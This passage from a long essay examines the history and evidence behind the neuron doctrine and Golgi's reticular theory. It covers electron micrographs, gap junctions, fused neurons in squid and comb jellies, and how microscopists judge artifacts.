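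Tomographers also see two membranes at these junctions, with protein between them. The protein's appearance varies more with treatment than the membranes' does. In the hair cells of the ear, for instance, a stained line in the cleft seems to be produced by glutaraldehyde and to belong to the outer layer of the receiving membrane. The two membranes, however, appear after osmium, aldehydes or rapid freezing, and also without any stain, so they are very unlikely to be artifacts of preparation.

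### The last defenders of a network

The first micrographs changed few minds, because most anatomists already accepted the neuron doctrine. A handful still described networks, including Philipp Stöhr, an anatomist in Bonn, who maintained in the 1950s that the nerves of the internal organs end in a continuous mesh. The early pictures of brainstem and giant fibres did not show those endings.

Cajal's supporters had also been wrong on some points. The micrographs of motor neurons that supported Held's and Auerbach's dense covering of endings attracted little attention, but they led Keith Richardson, a histologist at University College London, to develop a new preparation for the light microscope. It resembled Auerbach's and showed the same dense covering. In the early 1960s, Gray found axons that end on other axons in the spinal cord, and his colleague Michael Kidd found contacts in the retina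 between the processes of amacrine cells, which have no ordinary axon. Cajal had held that axon branches never make contact only with other axon branches. Golgi had been closer to the truth on that point, although the cells in Gray's pictures were separate.

The small size of the sample gave a determined reticularist a better argument. A micrograph covering 10 by 10 micrometres of a section 50 nanometres thick contains 5 cubic micrometres of tissue, or about three synapses at the density of the frozen mouse cortex. If a microscopist examines n randomly chosen junctions and finds no fusion, the true rate of fusion could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 300 junctions, this upper limit is 1 per cent. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains some 630 million synapses, so more than six million fusions could have gone unnoticed.

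If the threads of Golgi's network were fused, the network could not have been confined to so small a remainder. Golgi thought every nerve element contributed to it, so fusions should have been common wherever axons branch in the grey matter. This does not rule out fusions that are rare or limited to certain animals or kinds of cell, which microscopists would have to look for in the right places.

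## Gap junctions, fused neurons and how far they support the reticular theory

Researchers have found two kinds of exception to the view that neurons only touch. At some synapses, current flows directly from one neuron into the next through membrane channels at gap junctions, and in a few animals neurons fuse. Some neuroscientists have concluded that Golgi was partly right. Whether he was depends on which of the neuron doctrine's claims a finding contradicts, because neurons that share a current can still be separate cells.

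### The structure of a gap junction

At a gap junction, the membranes of two cells are only 2 to 4 nanometres apart, compared with about 20 at a chemical synapse, and protein channels bridge the space. Each cell contributes half of every channel, as Palacios-Prado, Huetteroth and Pereda (2014) describe in *Hemichannel composition and electrical synaptic transmission*. In vertebrates, each half consists of six connexin molecules. Invertebrates use an unrelated family of proteins, the innexins. When two halves dock, they form a pore 1.2 to 2 nanometres wide that connects the insides of the two cells.

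Ions and small molecules, up to a molecular weight of about 1,000, can pass through this pore, but most proteins are too big. A single neurofilament is about 10 nanometres thick, so the fibrils that Apáthy and Held reported passing from cell to cell cannot have run through gap junctions.

Physiologists measure the strength of an electrical synapse by its coupling coefficient. They change the voltage of one cell with a steady current and see how much of the change appears in the other. Current that crosses the junction has to leave through the second cell's own membrane, so the voltage divides between two resistances in series:

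V₂ / V₁ = R₂ / (R₂ + Rⱼ),

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltage changes in the first and second cell, R₂ is the resistance of the second cell and Rⱼ that of the junction. Suppose that the junction has a resistance of 900 megohms, the first cell 100 and the second 300. The coefficient from the first cell to the second is then 300 / 1,200 = 0.25, but in the other direction it is only 100 / 1,000 = 0.10. Signals can therefore pass better one way than the other even when the junction itself conducts equally well in both directions.

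### Furshpan and Potter's crayfish

A crayfish escapes from a threat by flipping its tail. Giant axons in its nerve cord start the movement by exciting giant motor fibres, which make the tail muscles contract. J. David Robertson photographed the synapse between these axons and motor fibres in 1953, but at the time he could not decide whether the space between its membranes was real.

In work published in full in 1959, Edwin Furshpan and David Potter placed microelectrodes inside the giant axon and the motor fibre near their junction, so that they could pass current into either one and record the voltage in both. When an impulse arrived in the giant axon, the voltage in the motor fibre followed with almost no delay and the same time course, which a chemical transmitter could hardly have achieved.

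The recordings also showed that the direction in which a voltage change could cross depended on whether it was positive or negative, which nobody expected of an electrical connection. When Furshpan and Potter made the inside of the giant axon more positive, the change spread to the motor fibre, but a positive change in the motor fibre did not spread back. Negative changes spread only from the motor fibre to the giant axon.

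Together, these results show that the junction is a rectifier, like the diode in an electronic circuit. Current flows when the giant axon is 20 millivolts more positive than the motor fibre, whether the experimenter raised the axon's voltage or lowered the fibre's. Hardly any current flows when the fibre is the more positive of the two.

Physiologists at the time usually explained current spreading between cells by an open bridge of protoplasm, and had proposed such bridges in heart muscle and among the neurons of a lobster's cardiac ganglion. According to Palacios-Prado and colleagues, the rectification in the crayfish helped to rule them out. The reasoning is sound, but one-way transmission alone would not have been enough, because an open bridge between two unequal fibres could also favour one direction, as in the example above. Such a bridge would favour the same direction for both positive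 and negative voltage changes. The preferred direction can reverse with the sign of the signal only if the junction's own resistance depends on the voltage across it.

Electron microscopists later confirmed that the cells have separate membranes. Hanna and Keeter (1978), in *The fine structure of a rectifying electrotonic synapse*, found two membranes lying close together that looked just like an ordinary arthropod gap junction, with particles about 20 nanometres apart, centre to centre. If each particle contains one pore 2 nanometres wide, pores take up about 3 of every 400 square nanometres of junction. Less than 1 per cent of the junction is therefore open, and the rest is membrane.

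They also found vesicles on the giant axon's side and none on the motor fibre's side. Vesicles on one side of a double membrane are usually a good sign of chemical transmission, but these lay beside a junction that works electrically. An anatomist with only the micrograph could easily have misjudged how this synapse transmits.

The rectification seems to depend on differences between the two cells. In the escape circuit of the fruit fly, the sending neuron makes one variant of an innexin and the receiving neurons make another, so the two halves of each channel differ. The large club endings on the Mauthner cell of fish are similar, with one connexin confined to the sending side. The two proteins would be hard to keep apart if the cells shared one cytoplasm. In 1933, Bartelmez and Hoerr correctly reported a sharp boundary at endings of this kind and took it as evidence against fusion, although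 current does cross the boundary.

### Electrical coupling in the mammalian cortex

For some years electrical synapses seemed specific to escape reflexes, where speed matters most. *A Rectifying Electrotonic Synapse* (1969) reported one in a vertebrate, the hatchetfish, between giant fibres in the brainstem and the fin motor neurons. The evidence was a very short delay and direct measurements of voltage spreading across the synapse in both directions.

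In 1999 two American groups, led by Shaul Hestrin and Barry Connors, found that electrical synapses are also common in the mammalian cortex. Both groups recorded from pairs of neighbouring inhibitory neurons in slices of rat brain. More than half of the pairs of the same type were electrically coupled. Connors's group also found that neurons of different types were rarely coupled. The junctions mostly link dendrites.

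Coupling through gap junctions is usually weak, with coefficients of about 0.1 or less. At a coefficient of 0.05, a steady change of 10 millivolts in one neuron produces a change of 0.5 millivolts in its neighbour. A smaller fraction of a nerve impulse gets through, because the impulse ends before the neighbour's membrane has had time to charge. One coupled neuron therefore cannot normally make another fire. But if ten neighbours change together, their effects add up to about 5 millivolts, which can determine when a neuron close to its threshold fires. Groups of inhibitory neurons can synchronise in this way.

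This is a problem for the claim that each neuron is a functional unit, and a bigger one for the law of dynamic polarization, since the signals pass from dendrite to dendrite in either direction.

### Giant axons made from many cells

The squid's giant axon is a case of real fusion. In 1932, John Young and Sereni concluded that nerve cells in cephalopods are separate. In 1939, Young reported that the processes of many neurons in the squid's stellate ganglion join to form a single giant axon. Hundreds of cell bodies can contribute to one axon. The review *Alternative neural systems* lists the giant axon as one of the relatively rare examples of a fused nervous structure.

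Fusion gives the squid wide axons, which conduct impulses faster. In an axon without myelin, impulse speed rises roughly with the square root of diameter, so an axon 500 micrometres wide conducts about ten times as fast as one of 5 micrometres. The squid escapes by squirting water from its mantle, and the widest axons run to the most distant muscle, so the whole mantle contracts at nearly the same time.

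Several of Waldeyer's claims are false for the neurons that fuse to form a giant axon. The axon does not belong to one cell or come from one embryonic cell, and the neurons that contribute to it cannot send separate messages because they share an output. But the fusion stops at the synapse, where J. David Robertson's micrographs showed membranes between one giant fibre and the next. The giant axon is best compared with a skeletal muscle fibre, which also forms by fusion and has a complete boundary around it. Golgi's network would have required fusion between the units that pass signals to one another.

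### The comb jelly's nerve net

Comb jellies, or ctenophores, are transparent sea animals that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs. They have no brain, but they have a net of nerve fibres under the skin. In 1880 Richard Hertwig suggested from stained specimens that some nerve cords in this net fuse, though his stains could not show what kind of connection it was.

In *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore* (2023), Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues examined the nerve net of *Mnemiopsis leidyi* with three-dimensional electron microscopy. They preserved whole one-day-old animals by high-pressure freezing, the method Korogod's group used on mouse cortex. Inside the microscope, a blade repeatedly shaved a slice from the specimen block, and the microscope imaged each newly exposed surface. From these images they reconstructed five neurons of the net, six neurons from the jelly beneath it and 22 probable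 sensory cells.

All five neurons of the net shared one continuous outer membrane. Burkhardt and colleagues found no chemical synapses or gap junctions between them. Their method could show gap junctions, because they saw some in the swimming plates of the same animals. Smaller sets of images from two other individuals gave the same result.

A tilted membrane can be invisible in a single section, as it could be in the first micrographs of synapses. This is unlikely to explain the apparent fusion here, because each fibre was imaged in series through the whole depth of the block, and no membrane closed it off at any level.

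They also injected a fluorescent dye that spreads within membranes into one cell of two-celled embryos. Most of the labelled tissue later lay in one half of the body, as expected, but cell bodies of the nerve net were labelled throughout the animal. This is consistent with the nerve net having a continuous membrane, but labelled neurons might also have migrated from one half to the other, so the electron microscopy is stronger evidence.

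The net is a large fused unit, but it still has boundaries with separate cells. It forms ordinary chemical synapses on the cells that drive the swimming plates, and some sensory cells form synapses on it.

No one knows how the net becomes continuous. Its cells might divide without separating completely, leaving something like Hensen's bridges of protoplasm, or they might grow towards one another and fuse, as Held supposed in vertebrates. It is also unclear how long the fusion lasts. The commentary *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* points out that the animals had just hatched and had only a few dozen neurons. Burkhardt and colleagues had already argued that young *Mnemiopsis* hunt and can soon reproduce, so this is not just a passing embryonic stage, but they still call for studies of adults and other species.

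A second case has since come from an older animal, a five-day-old *Mnemiopsis*. Jokura, Jasek and colleagues (2026), in *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst*, reconstructed 1,011 cells from its gravity-sensing organ. Three of the neurons were fused cells with two to five nuclei each. Unlike the neurons under the skin, these fused neurons form synapses on one another, and the largest also forms synapses on itself.

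Nobody yet knows how signals travel in either net. The review *Revisiting nerve nets* (Jokura and Jékely, 2026) says that the anatomy suggests conduction in all directions, but that researchers still need to test this by imaging the neurons' activity. Burkhardt and colleagues suspect that the ctenophore net may work partly by releasing chemicals along its length, because conduction in ctenophores is slow.

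### Nerve nets without fusion

Neurons that look like a continuous net may not be fused. The inner nerve net of *Hydra*, a freshwater polyp, looks continuous at low magnification, but a recent electron-microscope reconstruction, which Jokura and Jékely review, resolved it into 20 separate neurons. Each has small projections that interlock with its neighbours'. There are no chemical synapses between the neurons. Gap junctions seem likely at these contacts, though nobody has yet demonstrated them.

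In the jellyfish *Cyanea*, separate neurons meet at synapses that transmit equally well in both directions, as Bozler's observations had suggested for *Rhizostoma*. The polyp colony *Velella* may have a fused net, but Burkhardt and colleagues know of no electron-microscope study that confirms it.

Comb jellies also belong to one of the oldest branches of the animal family tree, and their nervous system may have evolved independently of ours. Golgi was cautious about Apáthy's evidence from worms, and the same caution applies to using comb jellies to defend Golgi.

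### Thin tubes between dendrites

Thin tubes reported in the mammalian cortex would bear more directly on his theory. In *Intercellular communication in the brain through a dendritic nanotubular network*, Chang, Krüssel and colleagues (2025) reported that these tubes connect the dendrites of neighbouring neurons. They watched the tubes form in cultured neurons, where calcium signals spread along them. In brain tissue, they used imaging and machine learning to distinguish the tubes from dendritic spines. The tubes also carried amyloid-beta, the protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease. In mice bred to develop amyloid-beta deposits, the tubes became more numerous before the deposits appeared.

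The tubes average about 3 micrometres long, are less than 400 nanometres wide and last a few hours, according to the review *Snapshot on Cell-to-Cell Communication Nanotubes*. The group also found similar structures in a public collection of electron micrographs of human brain.

In electron micrographs, the nanotubes between dendrites have closed ends, as Jategaonkar, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nanotubular networks in the aging brain*. A dendrite sends out a thin process that touches another dendrite, and a membrane still lies between them. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Brain Cells Form 'Pneumatic Tubes' to Spread Toxic Molecules* (2025) compares the nanotubes to the tubes that carry canisters around a factory. The comparison suggests an open passage from cell to cell, which the reticular theory requires, but the micrographs do not show one.

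Amyloid-beta is too large for a gap junction, so it is puzzling how it gets across. Jategaonkar and colleagues suggest that the membranes fuse briefly, the second cell swallows the protein at the point of contact, or the protein slides along the outside of the tube. Calcium signals are easier to explain, since they could pass through gap junctions at the tip. The tubes' importance in an adult brain is hard to judge because most of the evidence on what they do comes from young neurons in culture, and they have no specific molecular marker.

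The review *Breaking cellular boundaries* describes open tubes between cells in living zebrafish embryos, where researchers watched proteins and mitochondria move between the connected cells. Nobody has seen this happen through an open tube in the mammalian cortex. If brief membrane fusion explains the amyloid puzzle, cortical neurons would be continuous for short periods, which would be an exception to Cajal's rule that neurons touch but do not fuse.

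### Which claims fail, and where

| Finding | Contact without continuity | Each neuron acts individually | Neurons are separate cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crayfish giant synapse | Weakened, since ions and small molecules cross | Weakened | Holds |
| Coupled neurons in the cortex | Weakened in the same way | Weakened, since neighbours affect one another's timing | Holds |
| Squid giant axon | Fails inside the axon, holds at its synapses | Fails for the contributing cells | Fails for the contributing cells |
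| Comb jelly net under the skin | Fails inside the net | Not yet tested | Fails inside the net |
| Comb jelly gravity organ | Fails inside each fused neuron, holds between them | Not yet tested | Fails inside each fused neuron |
| Tubes between dendrites | Holds if the ends stay closed | Possibly weakened | Holds if the ends stay closed |

The entries for gap junctions are open to dispute. In *The Gliocentric Brain*, Robertson (2018; not the electron microscopist) argues that electrical synapses fit the reticular theory better because the cytoplasm of the two cells is continuous. It is continuous in the sense that an ion can travel from one cell to the other without entering the fluid outside. But if that made two cells one, most of the body would be a single cell, because gap junctions also connect the cells of the heart, the liver and many other organs. Biologists do not usually count liver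 cells as an exception to the cell theory.

### The case for Golgi

Bullock, Bennett and colleagues (2005) published the best-known statement of the revision, *The Neuron Doctrine, Redux*. They accept that part of the doctrine has held up, but argue that it no longer covers important aspects of how neurons work and that understanding the brain requires going beyond it. Their criticism is directed at the idea that the neuron is the sole unit of function, and it is compatible with neurons being separate cells.

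One of the group, R. Douglas Fields, went further the next year in his Scientific American article *Beyond the Neuron Doctrine*. He wrote that both sides were right, and cited gap junctions as evidence that "Golgi was right". His other examples included impulses that run backwards into dendrites, transmitters that neurons release away from synapses, and electric fields through which one axon affects another. He also described how circuits in a fetal rat's spinal cord and brain kept firing rhythmically together after John Greer's team blocked all synaptic transmission in its nervous system.

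Much of this list is evidence against the law of dynamic polarization, but little of it supports the reticular theory. For example, a neuron that sends impulses backwards into its own dendrites is still a separate cell. Fields himself says that the electron microscope left no doubt that neurons are stand-alone entities.

Golgi's view holds up best if his main point was that nerve cells work in groups, as Barbara's reading of the Nobel lecture suggests. Electrical coupling is one way they can do this, and Greer's result shows that neurons can coordinate without chemical synapses. On this reading, Golgi was right to doubt that single neurons normally act alone. But Cajal's circuits also contained many cells working together, and chemical synapses can synchronise neurons too, so group action does not favour Golgi's anatomy over Cajal's.

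Electrical synapses give very little support to the anatomy Golgi proposed. In the cortex they mostly join dendrites, which Golgi left out of his network, so they are closer to Gerlach's network. They also connect particular types of neuron with one another, while Golgi's network included every nerve element. Golgi cells in the cerebellum, for example, are electrically connected to one another mainly through dendrites in the molecular layer, above the layer where he drew his network.

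Golgi could not have learned about any of this from his stain either. Even the smallest grains of silver chromate that Spacek saw were several times as wide as the pore, so two electrically coupled neurons would look like two separate black cells, or more often like a single one. Gerlach published his theory in 1871, two years before Golgi announced his stain, the black reaction, although Burkhardt and colleagues write that both men based their theories on it. Researchers later found coupling and fusion with paired electrodes and electron microscopes, but these were not the continuities Golgi had drawn.

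Cajal left room for such findings. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* quotes his remark that the discontinuity of neurons "could sustain some exceptions", and calls this wise. But allowing an unspecified number of exceptions also makes the rule difficult to refute. The fused neurons of the squid and the comb jelly can easily count as exceptions as long as fusion is rare, but open tubes between dendrites could not if they proved common in the adult cortex.

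## Whether the neuron doctrine was justified when it was accepted

Most anatomists accepted the neuron doctrine more than fifty years before anyone saw the two membranes at a synapse. They turned out to be largely right, but whether they had good reasons depends on the date and on which of the doctrine's claims is in question. They had the following evidence at four dates:

- **1891:** Black-reaction slides showed endings that looked free, His's embryos had separate nerve cells, and Forel had found that degeneration stays within the cells whose fibres he cut.
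- **1906:** Newer stains, regrowing nerves, Harrison's first operations and Sherrington's reflexes supported the doctrine, but Apáthy, Bethe and Held had reported continuity.
- **1933:** Harrison had watched living fibres grow, Hoff had seen boutons disappear after he cut their axons, and Bartelmez and Hoerr had found a sharp boundary at one large synapse.
- **1955:** Electron micrographs showed complete membranes at a handful of synapses, and Eccles had recorded inhibition that fused fibres could hardly produce.

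### The usual account

In the usual account, Cajal refuted the reticular theory in 1888, and other anatomists needed only to learn of his evidence to be convinced. *Cajal's contributions to vestibular research*, for example, credits him with "the first scientific evidence" for an idea that His and Forel had only proposed. Cajal gave much the same account in 1907.

Late in 1888, Cajal felt that foreign anatomists ignored his papers or mentioned them with contempt. He joined the German Anatomical Society and took his slides to its meeting in Berlin in October 1889. Kölliker, professor of anatomy at Würzburg and editor of a leading zoological journal, showed the most interest. According to Hektoen International (2023), he abandoned Golgi's network for Cajal's view. Kölliker also learned Spanish, Bock reports, and Cajal thought his own ideas spread quickly because of Kölliker's authority. Waldeyer's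 review followed two years later.

Other anatomists may have relied on Kölliker's judgment, but he had seen Cajal's slides himself and did not simply defer to him. He continued to dismiss the dendritic spines as artifacts until at least 1896.

Bock objects that the usual account leaves out earlier evidence. In 1881 Armauer Hansen found that motor nerves in leeches end on the muscle in triangular thickenings and do not rejoin. In 1884 the Swedish anatomist Gustaf Retzius described free nerve endings in the inner ears of fishes, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. These findings make Cajal less of a lone discoverer, but they hardly count against Golgi's theory, because they come from muscle and the ear, and Golgi placed his network in the grey matter.

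The usual account also exaggerates what Waldeyer's review settled. Waldeyer took no position on whether neurons touch or fuse. In the passage that Golgi quoted, he even allowed that sensory impulses could travel through a neuron in either direction, which conflicts with the law of dynamic polarization. An anatomist in 1891 could therefore accept all of Waldeyer's summary and still reject much of what the doctrine later included.

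### The revival of reticular views

Around 1900, neurofibril stains revived reticular views, and Apáthy, Bethe, Nissl and Held attacked the neuron doctrine or some part of it. In his 1906 Nobel lecture, Golgi said the doctrine was "going out of favour", but he added that most physiologists, anatomists and pathologists still supported it, and that clinicians who wanted to seem up to date accepted its ideas "like articles of faith".

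The evidence supports Golgi's second statement better than his first. DeFelipe describes the doctrine as the most widely accepted theory by the end of the nineteenth century. In 1906 the Swedish histologist Emil Holmgren evaluated Golgi's work for the Nobel Committee. He counted the reticular theory among the findings that had turned out to be wrong, according to *Speed read*, an article on the Nobel Prize website. Yet Cajal listed Holmgren, along with Held, among the "new reticularists". Apparently an anatomist could believe that some axon endings fuse with the cells beneath them and still reject Golgi's network.

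Golgi also complained that many authors now used "neuron" simply to mean a nerve cell. If he was right, the word's popularity is a poor guide to how many people believed the doctrine, since a writer could use the word without having any opinion on whether nerve cells fuse.

The doctrine's opponents did not agree on an alternative. Nissl wrote of a "central grey", meaning whatever lies between the cells and the ends of the myelinated fibres. Golgi dismissed this as speculation, and objected that Nissl denied the nerve network without first making sure he could check it.

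### Cajal's defences of 1907 and 1933

In July 1907, seven months after his Nobel lecture, Cajal had to defend the neuron doctrine again, this time in Spain. His friend Eduardo García Solá, a pathologist and the rector of the University of Granada, had written about the "decadence of the neuron". Cajal replied that the doctrine had instead undergone a renaissance in the previous three years, thanks to better stains and new work on regrowing nerves. Partsalis and colleagues, who translated the reply, found that three Spanish journals and one in Argentina had published it.

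Cajal admitted that "panic" had spread among the doctrine's defenders, but the cause was the theory that chains of cells form nerve fibres. That theory threatened the doctrine's claim about the embryonic origin of nerve fibres, not its claim about contact between nerve cells. Cajal also mocked his opponents for having six or eight hypotheses that contradicted one another. This argument is weak because one of the hypotheses could still have been true. He also blamed much of the opposition on young researchers' hunger for fame, which is no stronger an argument.

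The article is inconsistent about whether the doctrine is a theory. Early on, Cajal says that the neuron concept is not a theory but "a pure and simple expression of facts from observation". Later he reassures his friends that the concept's failure would not harm his work, because he relies on facts and not on theories. But if the concept only expressed observed facts, it could not fail if those facts were true. His second position is better, because he had observed where fibres seemed to end and inferred that neurons are separate.

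Cajal wrote that he would join the reticularists if they showed him one constant, clear fact in their favour, even one no larger than a grain of mustard. This put the whole burden of proof on his opponents, though a light microscope could not clearly show either a very small fusion or the absence of one. Cajal ended more cautiously than he had begun: "the neuron is the truth, or so it seems".

Partsalis and colleagues think that Cajal's long 1908 reply to Apáthy in effect ended this reticularist campaign. But Cajal had correctly predicted that Held's theory would replace those of Bethe and Apáthy. In 1933, the year before he died, he was still arguing the case in a book titled, in English, *Neuron Theory or Reticular Theory?* There he granted that a network would explain the spread of impulses very simply, but he called this simplicity "more apparent than real" and asked whether the theory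 fitted the facts.

Bock quotes a later neuroscientist's view that the 1933 book "finally laid to rest" the question. This gives the book too much credit, since Stöhr and a few others went on describing networks into the 1950s. In the book, Cajal summed up a lifetime of slides, which could not overcome the resolution limit, and other people produced the new evidence of those years.

### The revisionist account

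Guillery, who wrote about the doctrine's history in 2005 and 2007, objects to treating it as the cell theory applied to nervous tissue. The cell theory requires only that nervous tissue consist of cells. The neuron doctrine adds, among other things, that each neuron is a unit of function and that signals run through it in one direction. Guillery argues that many of these additions are no longer defensible. He regards the doctrine as a practical tool, particularly useful for understanding the brain's long pathways, but not as an accurate account of nerve cells in general.

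Revisionists can also point out that two membranes 20 nanometres apart look like continuous tissue under even the best light microscope, so Held was not being careless when he reported fusion. He and Auerbach drew the nerve endings covering motor neurons more accurately than their critics did.

The philosopher Mundale, in *Neuroanatomical Foundations of Cognition*, similarly argues that observation alone could not decide between the theories. She adds that wider theories did not settle the question either. Golgi's network suited the view that the brain works as a whole, while separate neurons suited localisation, the view that different areas have different functions. But in her account, scientists were as divided over localisation as they were over neurons.

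The two theories may not have been so evenly matched. Parker (2018), in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, writes that the localisation of functions in the cortex seems to have won general acceptance after a demonstration in London in 1881. If so, localisation supported Cajal's view from the start. But that support could not have been strong, because a continuous network could still have denser connections in some places than in others, and Golgi himself accepted loosely bounded territories.

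The reports of continuity are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each described it in a different place. Golgi put it among the branches of axons, Bethe in a net on the surfaces of cells, and Held between the axon's end-foot and the cell beneath. So although all three were capable observers, none of them confirmed the others. Cajal's free endings had more support, because other anatomists found the same endings on the same cells, and with different stains.

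### Indirect evidence and the separate claims

A theory can be justified without direct observation. Parker gives the example of Neptune, which Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified the planet. But Le Verrier later used the same reasoning to infer a planet inside the orbit of Mercury, and no such planet exists. Indirect evidence supports a theory only to the extent that it rules out other explanations, and the evidence for the neuron doctrine did this much better for some of the doctrine's claims than for others.

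| Claim | When the evidence became good | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One cell in the adult | By 1891 | Stained axons and dendrites continuous with a cell body |
| Nutritional unit | By 1891 for nerve fibres | Degeneration after a cut |
| One embryonic origin | Between 1906 and 1910 | Regrowing nerves, Harrison's operations and cultures |
| Contact without fusion | Fairly good by 1933, direct by 1955 | Lost endings, one-way conduction, then electron micrographs |
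| Functional unit | Never for the strong claim that neurons act singly | Reflexes and recordings fitted it but did not require it |

Mundale lists independent confirmation among the reasons the doctrine eventually won acceptance. The doctrine did have several independent kinds of evidence, but most of them supported different claims within it. For example, Harrison's cultures were excellent evidence that an axon grows from one cell, but they did not show whether its tip later fuses with another neuron. In 1891 the case for contact rather than fusion depended almost entirely on apparent free endings and Forel's experiments. Because all the claims shared one name, evidence for one could easily seem to support the rest.

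A defender could answer that the claims do support one another to some extent. If a neuron begins as a separate cell and depends on its own cell body, one would expect it to keep its own boundary, as most cells do. Bock finds it puzzling that reticularists accepted a network when the cell theory was already well established. But anatomists knew of at least one exception, the muscle fibre, which has many nuclei inside one membrane. Neurons' long branches also made them look very unlike other cells, as Mundale points out. The cell theory was therefore a reason to favour separate neurons, but not a strong one.

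By 1891, anatomists had good reason to reject Gerlach's network of dendrites and to treat nerve fibres as parts of cells. The idea that nerve cells touch without fusing was a sensible guess, and Waldeyer was wise not to commit himself to it.

In Stockholm, Ramón y Cajal conceded much of this. He said his account of the shapes of nerve cells could be considered definitive, but some physiological conclusions drawn from it were open to challenge. He also allowed that hidden threads might tie the brain's neurons together "as creepers attach the trees of tropical forests". In 1907 he imagined a new method revealing such threads, and said they would add to the contacts he had found without replacing them.

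Physiology could have helped Cajal argue against such threads. An impulse sent backwards into a motor neuron does not reach the sensory fibres, so any hidden threads must conduct poorly or in only one direction, and they would not be much like Golgi's network. By 1906 this was a better argument against a hidden network than any slide, but Cajal did not use it in his lecture.

Guillery's case against the doctrine's additional claims mostly concerns whether they hold up today, not whether anatomists once had good reason to believe them. The claim about embryonic origin, for instance, was well supported by 1910, even though the squid's giant axon later turned out to be an exception. The discovery of electrical synapses in the 1950s does not weaken Cajal's earlier reasoning. Kruger separates the two questions in *Whither withered Golgi?*, accepting that Golgi's network was wrong while calling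 for a fresh look at the doctrine.

The claim that each neuron is a functional unit was poorly supported in 1891. Nobody could yet record from a single neuron in the brain, so anatomists were inferring how neurons act from their shapes. Later work on coupled neurons weakened the claim.

### Tracing pathways

Anatomists also had a practical reason to adopt the doctrine. If each fibre belongs to one cell and ends in a definite place, they can follow a pathway through the brain step by step. In his Nobel lecture, Cajal traced vision through four sets of connections:

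1. from the rods and cones of the retina to the bipolar cells;
2. from the bipolar cells to the ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve;
3. from those axons to cells in the middle of the brain;
4. from these cells to the visual cortex at the back of the brain.

Salomon Henschen's studies of diseased brains supported the last step. Golgi's theory was much less useful to anatomists, because he followed the sensory fibres of the spinal cord only to where their branches "become lost in the diffuse network of the grey matter".

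Success of this kind is some evidence for the doctrine, but only for some of its claims. A cut fibre that degenerates as far as its ending shows the anatomist where the pathway goes. It would do so even if a few thin threads joined the ending to the next cell, provided that the damage stopped there. Tracing therefore supports the claims that a fibre belongs to one cell and depends on it, but it is hardly evidence that neurons touch without being joined. Cajal seems to have understood this. When he listed the work that would survive if neurons proved not to be separate, he included the courses of pathways, the branching of axons and the different types of neuron.

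Mundale gives another example of the doctrine's usefulness. In 1909 the German neurologist Korbinian Brodmann published a map that divided the human cortex into more than 40 areas according to the type, density and arrangement of their cells. She argues that his work depended on treating neurons as largely independent units. This seems too strong, because Brodmann could have compared cell bodies in the same way even if the tips of their axons had been fused, though he might have found it harder to argue that each area has its own function.

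### Change without a revolution

The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn described scientific revolutions in which a field replaces its paradigm, meaning its shared concepts and practices, with an incompatible one. Parker argues that the neuron doctrine did not arise in this way, because the field had no dominant idea for it to overthrow. He also does not think a new tool caused the change, since both sides used the black reaction. He gives more credit to Sherrington's work on reflexes and to Cajal's decision to study young and simple tissue.

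Parker may understate how much support the reticular theory had. Cajal described the theories of Gerlach and Golgi as "reigning at the time", and Bock says that leading European researchers supported the reticular theory. But Gerlach and Golgi disagreed about which branches form the network, so they hardly shared a paradigm.

The two sides also seem to have understood each other. Golgi set out the doctrine fairly, in three numbered claims, before he attacked it. Bethe lent Cajal his slides, and Cajal and Held examined each other's. Both sides lacked a microscope that could settle the disagreement.

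Bock cites Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. That fits Golgi, who never changed his mind, but Kölliker changed his at 72, after seeing Cajal's slides in Berlin. Marinesco and Dohrn had both supported the theory that chains of cells form nerve fibres, but abandoned it within a few years of the new evidence from regrowing nerves and embryos. The evidence on whether nerve cells fuse was much weaker, and on that question Auerbach turned away from the neuron doctrine and joined Held, who thought they did.

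## How microscopists tell artifacts from real structure

Cajal dismissed Held's fusions as accidental images, but neither man knew enough about the chemistry of silver stains to show which images to trust. Bechtel, in *The Epistemology of Evidence in Cognitive Neuroscience*, calls the Golgi stain an extreme example of this problem. Anatomists relied on it for a century without knowing why it stains only a few neurons.

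The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* treats artifacts as data that represent the specimen incorrectly, not as anything the method produced, since a method produces every image. Repeating a procedure is not enough to rule out an artifact, because a faulty procedure can give the same false result every time.

### Judging a stain by its results

According to Bechtel, scientists judge a poorly understood technique mainly by the evidence it produces. They ask whether:

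- the results are repeatable and well defined, with a clear pattern;
- the results agree with those of other techniques;
- the results fit theories they already find plausible.

The black reaction easily passes the test of definite results because it sharply outlines the same kinds of cell in the same layers, but artifacts can also be sharp and regular.

Bechtel gives two reasons to be wary of agreement between techniques. Scientists most want a new technique to show what no other technique can, and in those cases they have nothing to compare it with. They also often adjust a new technique until its results match those of an older one, as Cajal did when he modified methylene blue staining until it showed dendritic spines. Bechtel considers this a form of calibration. Such adjustment is reasonable when the older result is secure, but when the older result is in dispute, some of the agreement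 comes from the adjustment.

The plausibility test was largely circular in the dispute over neurons, because anatomists judged the stain by the theories they were using it to test. Golgi assumed that an axon continued into his network after he lost sight of it. Cajal treated reported fusions as accidents because they conflicted with the free endings he took to be the rule. An anatomist who uses the neuron doctrine to decide which fibres have stained completely cannot then count those fibres as evidence for it.

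The test avoids circularity if the plausible theory has independent support. Bechtel gives the example of Paul Broca, a French surgeon who in 1861 examined the brain of a patient who had lost his speech. Broca found damage centred on part of the left frontal lobe and argued that this region controls articulate speech. Later cases fitted his claim imperfectly, but it became more plausible partly because the region lies close to areas that control the movements of speaking. Waller's law and the one-way conduction of reflexes gave anatomists similar independent support, since neither depends on how silver behaves in tissue.

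The sociologist Harry Collins described a general form of circular reasoning in science called the experimenter's regress. Scientists trust data because a reliable instrument produced them, but they judge the instrument reliable because it produces the right data. Palay came close to this reasoning when he preferred fixation methods that removed features he already considered false.

### Different instruments and direct intervention

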